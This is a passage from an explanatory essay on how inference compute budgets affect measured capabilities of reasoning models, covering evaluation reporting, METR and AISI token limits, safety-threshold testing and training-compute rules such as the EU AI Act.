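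Block needs the machine to be possible only in principle, so his point survives the usual objection that nobody could build it. But the objection matters for real models. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible texts of just 100 tokens, and even if only a minute fraction were sensible, they would far outnumber the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. A network much smaller than a list of all the sensible texts can answer a huge range of new questions only if it has found regularities and computes from them. Success on many unfamiliar problems is therefore good evidence against pure lookup, although memorised answers could still explain success on familiar ones.

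A reasoning model would also need a suitable internal process. A visible trace isn't enough to establish this, because models have found routes through mazes while writing traces of other mazes. An invalid trace doesn't show that the answer came from a lookup table, either. Experiments that change an intermediate result and follow the effect on the answer are more informative, because changing one entry in a lookup table wouldn't systematically alter the others.

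### Intelligence as efficient learning

François Chollet, who designed the first ARC test, defined intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. His measure accounts for what the system knew beforehand, how much experience it needed and how far the new tasks differ from that experience. A program with enough built-in knowledge or practice can reach any level of skill at chess without being intelligent in this sense. Chollet's objection to judging a system by skill alone resembles Block's, but he proposes measuring prior knowledge and experience instead of inspecting the process.

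Suppose two systems start with the same knowledge and learn to play a new game equally well, one after 20 rounds and the other after 20,000. The first is more intelligent by Chollet's standard.

Chollet's main formula includes knowledge and experience but not computation, though he mentions computing time and energy as other kinds of efficiency that one could measure. This omission matters for reasoning models such as o3, which scored higher on ARC-AGI-1 at a higher compute setting with the same training and example grids. A formula without compute would give o3 a higher intelligence score at that setting, while one that counted compute against the score would rate the setting as much less efficient.

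Budget and capability do compete on this stricter version, at least partly, because a system that needs a lot of search to solve an unfamiliar problem has shown less intelligence than one that needs little. A reasoning model would have to learn from few examples and also use little computation on them. Astra needed fewer actions than most people on ARC-AGI-3, which is the right kind of evidence for efficient use of experience. But a fair comparison would also have to count what the model and the people had learned beforehand, and nobody has a common unit for measuring what a person learns in childhood and what a model learns from its training data.

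### Using limited computation well

Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths, in *Resource-rational analysis* (2020), treat the mind as a system that makes the best use of limited time and computing power. They ask which way of thinking best balances expected benefit against the time and computing power it uses, rather than comparing people with an ideal reasoner. Apparent mistakes can then be sensible ways to save effort. Someone estimating the boiling point of water on Mount Everest may start at 100°C, adjust downwards and stop too early. The answer is biased, but if a few degrees don't matter, further adjustment isn't worth the effort.

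Chess gives unusually good evidence about how people allocate their thinking time. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (Russek, Acosta‐Kane and colleagues, 2025) examined over 12 million online games. Players thought longer in positions where more computation was more useful, and this tendency was greater in stronger players. Part of being good at chess therefore seems to be knowing when to think longer, although the data can't show whether this skill causes better play or comes from understanding the positions better.

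On this view, a mind has to work within a budget, and using it well is part of cognition. The budget and capability readings are then compatible, but a reasoning model has to meet a demanding standard, which is to think longer when that helps and stop when it doesn't. Current models mostly failed to do this when they had to divide one budget across a whole exam, and Wang's comparison of right and wrong answers suggests that they also tend to keep going where people would give up.

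Whether persistence is a fault depends on what is lost by continuing. A chess player's clock runs down, so time spent on one move isn't available for the next. When a model is answering a single question, writing another 10,000 tokens has no downside for the model unless its developer penalized length in training, but the user pays for those tokens and waits. A model can therefore use compute as its training rewarded and still waste it from the user's point of view.

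This freedom to choose the penalty for thinking is also the approach's main weakness. With a suitable penalty, almost any behaviour becomes optimal, including giving up at once. Russek and colleagues guard against this by measuring the actual disadvantage of using time in online chess. A test of whether a model allocates its thinking rationally would likewise have to set the penalty per token before looking at the results.

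### The case against human terms

A sceptic can reply that words such as "effort", "trying" and "competence" bring in assumptions that hold for people but not for language models. Human effort is tiring and competes with other things a person could be doing, whereas an effort setting changes how much text a model tends to write. People who can add three-digit numbers can almost always add two-digit ones, so a single scale of difficulty works reasonably well for them. The same order of difficulty may not hold for a model, as gpt-oss-120b's equal token counts for short and long sums suggest.

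Centaur is a language model that its developers presented as a guide for theories of human cognition because it predicts people's behaviour in psychological experiments. Vankov and colleagues report that it repeated 256 digits perfectly in a memory test where most people manage about seven. A model can therefore match people under the conditions of the original experiments and behave quite differently from them when the conditions change.

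This is a good reason not to infer human processes from human-sounding traces or similar response times. De Varda himself doubts that the models think in the language of their traces, which often contain errors or nonsense even when the answer is right. The objection is weaker against the distinction between ability and effort, because researchers can state that distinction without psychology. They can check whether two models differ in accuracy at the same compute, and whether changing an intermediate result changes the answer.

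Some human terms, such as "trying", are harder to replace. A model that refuses a task and a model that can't do it may both score zero, and more compute may help neither. But a different prompt could make the first model succeed. To describe this difference, a tester still needs something like Harding and Sharadin's notion of trying.

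## How should a capability be reported when it depends on the budget?

If a model's capability depends on its compute budget, a test score is incomplete unless it states that budget. Testers often publish a single score without the budget, and readers use it to rank models, even though a different budget could reverse the ranking.

### Two models whose curves cross

Suppose two models take the same test. With 10,000 tokens per task, model A solves 40% of the tasks and model B solves 25%. Each tenfold increase in tokens adds 5 points to A's score and 15 to B's.

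| Tokens per task | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 40% | 25% |
| 100,000 | 45% | 40% |
| 1 million | 50% | 55% |
| 10 million | 55% | 70% |

The curves cross at about 316,000 tokens. Model A does better below that point and model B does better above it, so which model is more capable depends on the budget. If one model did better at every budget tested, it would be the more capable one within that range.

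Averaging each curve doesn't solve the problem, because the choice of range affects which average is higher. On a logarithmic scale, A averages 45% and B 40% between 10,000 and 1 million tokens, but both average 47.5% if the range extends to 10 million.

The unit used to measure the budget matters too. At 1 million tokens, B leads by 5 points, but if A's tokens cost $2 per million and B's cost $20, B also costs ten times as much. The same $20 would buy 10 million tokens from A, which would then also score 55%. When the budget is measured in dollars, A is the better model below $20 per task.

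Real models can also switch ranks as the budget changes. On Argo-Bench, GPT-6.1 Sol led Claude Sonnet 5.5 by 10.5 points at medium effort and trailed it by 2.3 at extra-high. The 2.3-point gap is well within the margin of error, but someone who saw only the medium scores would have expected Sol to be well ahead at extra-high too.

Curves can also cross when the same models use the budget differently. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones that used the same total number of tokens, counting the ten as a success if any of them was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many subjects, ten attempts did better once the total passed about 219,000 tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, one long attempt did better until the total reached at least 23 million, presumably because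 a tenth of a smaller budget wasn't enough to finish the work.

### What to report with a score

Hariri and colleagues argue that a test should match the system people will use. A company that gives its customers one answer at low effort should test one answer at low effort. A programming team whose software tests reject bad code can reasonably report the best of several attempts.

In their own results, the gap between medium and high effort depends on how accuracy is measured. They ran gpt-oss-20b 80 times on each of 186 competition mathematics problems. At least one attempt was right on 91.9% of the problems at medium effort and 93.5% at high effort, a gap of 1.6 percentage points. When another model had to pick one of the 80 answers without knowing the solution, accuracy was 75.8% at medium and 81.7% at high, a gap of 5.9 points.

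A model's measured capability can also depend on how reliably it must succeed. Across 20 model configurations on an earlier set of competition problems, the median share of problems solved at least once in 80 attempts was 82%, but the median for problems solved all 80 times was 15%. One success is enough for a mathematician looking for a proof, but someone who lets a model make payments needs it to succeed every time.

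A complete report could still be short. Here is an invented example:

> Model X, at high effort, solved 55% of 100 tasks. It made one attempt per task, with a limit of 10 million tokens including input, at an average cost of $6. It had a command line but no internet access, and hidden software tests checked its final submission. It reached the token limit on 12% of tasks. Doubling the limit from 5 to 10 million tokens had raised its score by 3 percentage points.

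The phrase "including input" is there because an agent rereads its history on every call. If the history grows evenly from nothing to 100,000 tokens over 100 calls, the model reads about 5 million tokens in total. A limit of 5 million total tokens is therefore far tighter than a limit of 5 million written tokens.

A report should state which tools the model could use, because tools can change what the test measures. For example, all eight models in Sun and colleagues' study solved fewer SWE-Bench Pro tasks at their highest effort once they could no longer look up the official fixes.

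Anyone reporting a capability also has to specify which answer counts. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit up to 999 answers per run and gave credit if any was right, even when the model received no feedback. When they counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks. The largest drop was on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one.

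If a verifier chooses the answer, its compute belongs in the budget. Hariri and colleagues write the total as

total compute = generating answers + evaluating them,

where evaluation includes the work of scoring, comparing and deciding when to stop. This can be a large amount. A method that compares every pair among 80 answers needs 3,160 comparisons, so two systems that each generate 80 answers may use very different amounts of compute.

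It also helps to know whether the model could see its limit. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a feature that shows Claude a running countdown of the tokens left for a task, so it can prioritize and finish in time. A model without a countdown may be only halfway through its work when it reaches the limit. According to *Setting Limits*, the UK AI Security Institute's guide to its testing software, a run that reaches its message limit is scored on whatever it has produced so far, which usually means it fails.

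### How METR and AISI set their limits

METR, a research non-profit, reports a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model is predicted to complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR runs a model six times on each task, with a limit on tokens and time, and then checks whether the token limit was high enough.

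METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) shows one way to check whether a token budget is limiting a model's score. Claude Opus 4.5 had a budget of 8 million tokens and GPT-5 had 16 million. The tester plotted the score at each token count, counting any run still unfinished at that point as a failure. For Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming software, the curve hadn't clearly levelled off by 8 million tokens, so the tester repeated the measurement with 32 million. The preliminary estimate of the time horizon barely changed.

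This result shows that curves drawn from saved runs can mislead. The model received messages telling it how many tokens were left, so it may have finished late only because it had tokens to spare. With a smaller limit, it might have worked faster and done better than the curve suggests. A curve that is still rising is a good reason to run a larger test, but it doesn't show what the result will be.

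AISI, a government body, limits models for a different reason, which is to keep results comparable over the years. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* tracks models' time horizon, the length of cybersecurity task they complete 80% of the time, and allows only 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI says that this limit understates what the models can do. Without it, the newest models would succeed so often that AISI couldn't calculate a time horizon from its current tasks.

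AISI includes the token limit when it explains a result, and few published scores are as explicit. It says, for example, that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take experts 16 minutes, if it has 2.5 million tokens per task and the tasks resemble those in the test.

A fixed token limit makes scores comparable, but it can make progress look slower or faster than it is. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the time horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. If newer models gain more from large budgets, as AISI reports, the time horizon could be growing faster at a higher limit. But a model that learns to do the same work with fewer tokens also scores better under a tight limit, even if it can't do anything new with a larger budget.

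To see what models could do beyond the limit, AISI and the security company Irregular gave them much larger budgets. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that success rose roughly with the logarithm of the tokens used, and that newer models gained more than older ones. For about 8% of AISI's tasks, models succeeded only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The samples were too small to estimate success rates precisely, and AISI notes that METR's software tests may not show the same continued gains.

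### Is the curve still rising?

McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, extended this approach to other subjects. They gave six OpenAI and Anthropic models far more tokens than testers usually allow. When a model's history grew too long, software replaced the older part with the model's own summary. The table shows the average gain from raising the usual limit to theirs, and the last column gives that gain per tenfold increase in the limit.

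| Benchmark | Usual limit | New limit | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The paper concludes that both software benchmarks, Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, have little left to gain beyond the usual limits. For Terminal-Bench this is misleading, because the new limit was only 37% higher than the old one. Per tenfold increase, its curve was steeper than that of Humanity's Last Exam. (The FrontierMath figure rests on only 12 problems and varied widely between models.)

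The researchers do have a separate test for whether a curve is still rising. If y(B) is the score in percentage points at budget B, and the test stops at budget L, the slope at the limit is

(y(L) − y(L/2)) / log₁₀ 2.

A curve counts as still rising if the score gains at least 1 point per tenfold increase in budget. By this test, all six models were still improving on Terminal-Bench at 10 million tokens, but none was on HealthBench.

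The threshold is very low, though, since one point per tenfold increase in budget is 0.3 points for the last doubling. Each Terminal-Bench curve comes from 430 runs, so two late successes are enough to pass the threshold. On FrontierMath, with 60 runs per curve, one late success is enough, because it adds 1.7 points. Reporting the gain from the last doubling with its margin of error would be more informative than reporting only whether a curve passes.

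Reporting the share of runs that reached the token limit is also useful. Without feedback, 34% of Terminal-Bench runs used up all their tokens, which supports the view that the limit held models back. In Hariri and colleagues' tests, 16% of gpt-oss-20b's high-effort answers reached the 81,920-token limit and none of its low-effort answers did, so comparing the two settings may understate the benefit of high effort.

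A curve can also level off because of another rule in the test. McFadyen and colleagues stopped a run once a judge model found three similar answers in a row. When the models got no feedback, this rule ended at least 92% of the runs on every benchmark except Terminal-Bench. More tokens might have produced nothing new in those runs, but a different prompt or a fresh start could have helped.

### Plotting scores against cost

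Some leaderboards already show the budget. ARC Prize plots scores against cost per task. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a Princeton project that tests AI agents, plots accuracy against cost and marks the systems for which no other system is both more accurate and cheaper.

Plotting scores against dollar cost can show waste that effort labels don't. With ARC Prize's standard harness, for example, GPT-6 Astra scored lower and cost more at its low effort setting than at its maximum. Dollar cost also allows comparisons between models whose tokens require different amounts of compute.

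However, prices change quickly. If the cost of a given level of performance falls by a factor of five to ten each year, as Epoch AI estimates, last year's plot is a poor guide to what a user would pay now. If a report also gives token counts, readers can recalculate the cost at current prices.

AISI describes another measure, cost per success, which Irregular proposed. It is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. The table gives an invented example.

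| Token limit | Success rate | Average cost of an attempt | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | $1 | $50 |
| 10 million | 25% | $5 | $20 |
| 50 million | 40% | $16 | $40 |

A low limit cuts off attempts that would have succeeded, and a high one uses tokens on attempts that have already gone wrong. AISI suggests that the lowest point, here 10 million tokens, can help testers choose a limit without overspending. That limit is reasonable for estimating what a task would cost a user, but it is too low for testing the most a model can do, because in this example the model solves many more tasks with 50 million tokens.

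### Dangerous capabilities and well-funded users

AI companies use test results to decide when a model needs stricter safeguards. If a model fails a dangerous task when tested with a small token budget, the result is only a lower bound on what it could do with a larger one. AISI gives the hypothetical example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. The higher rate could be enough to cross a safety threshold.

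Someone could also use the 50 million tokens for 25 short attempts. If each had an independent 5% chance of success, at least one would succeed 72% of the time. A safety test also needs several attempts at each task, with separate results per task, because an average can hide tasks that the model never solves.

Such budgets aren't expensive. AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, so $10,000 would pay for about a thousand of them. A state or a large criminal group could spend far more on one important target.

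A test can also make a model look more dangerous than it would be in practice. AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders, and some tests give the model feedback on whether its answer is correct, which an attacker may not get. The lower bound applies to the task as tested, and a larger budget doesn't remove the differences between the test and the real world.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set out how each company decides which safeguards a model needs. The 2025 versions both asked testers to consider what a realistic attacker could get from the model, but neither set a token or dollar budget for judging this. OpenAI's version also called for testing with the most capable system settings. That partly specifies a budget, but a user can run the model at its highest effort setting once or a thousand times.

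In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a 2026 talk at the machine-learning conference ICML, Noam Brown called for performance to be reported as a curve against compute and for preparedness frameworks to be updated to allow for realistic high-compute use. Such a framework would still have to specify whose budget counts as realistic. McFadyen and colleagues point out that both ends of the curve matter for safety, since high-budget results show what well-funded groups could do and low-budget results show what almost anyone could do.

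A framework could therefore set one threshold for $100 per target and another for $1 million. If the larger test is too expensive to run, testers would have to extrapolate from smaller budgets. AISI suggests research into such extrapolation, but the results so far show how it could go wrong. On AISI's longest simulated attack, the weakest model's score levelled off early and stayed low, while the scores of several stronger models were still rising at 100 million tokens.

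A company that runs its model on its own servers can also limit how much compute each customer uses, or monitor heavy users more closely. That makes a test at a limited budget more relevant, provided attackers can't get around the limit by using many accounts. Once a company publishes a model's parameters, it can no longer do either.

### Rules based on training compute

Some laws use training compute to identify models that need more scrutiny. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Its developer then has extra duties, including testing the model and reducing serious risks.

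Toby Ord and Lennart Heim, who studies how governments can regulate computing power, have argued that inference scaling weakens rules based on training compute thresholds. Training compute is a useful warning sign only if it predicts what a model can do. When users can improve results by using more compute for each answer, two models with the same training compute can perform very differently. The threshold also doesn't count this extra compute, because it is used after training.

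Even a very long answer uses little compute compared with training. At two operations per parameter per token, a model with 100 billion parameters would need about 10¹⁹ operations to process 50 million tokens, which is a millionth of the EU threshold.

Reasoning training creates a similar gap. Suppose a developer trains a model with 3 × 10²⁴ operations and then adds 20% for reasoning training, bringing the total to 3.6 × 10²⁴, well below the threshold. If the reasoning training helps as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, as in Epoch AI's rough central estimate, the model could do as well on some mathematics and science tests as one trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations.

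Defenders of training thresholds can reply that training still determines what a model can do with a larger budget. McFadyen and colleagues' results support this. Later models solved a wider range of tasks on all six benchmarks in that part of the analysis and succeeded more consistently on five. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off earlier, while later ones generally kept improving. A user with a weak model therefore can't assume that a larger budget will make up the difference.

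But this evidence is about newer models, which may also have better data, reasoning training or practice with tools, and the study doesn't separate the effects of these from the effect of more training operations. The reply is therefore a good defence of regulating at the training stage, but a weaker defence of counting operations to decide which models to regulate.

The EU rule allows exceptions to its training-compute threshold. A developer can argue that a model above the threshold doesn't pose the presumed risks, and the European Commission can designate a model below it. Training compute can therefore still serve as a first filter, since regulators can know it before anyone tests the model. To catch a smaller model that becomes dangerous with long thinking, regulators would also need test results at large budgets, which the developer would have to produce before the model crossed any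 threshold requiring them.
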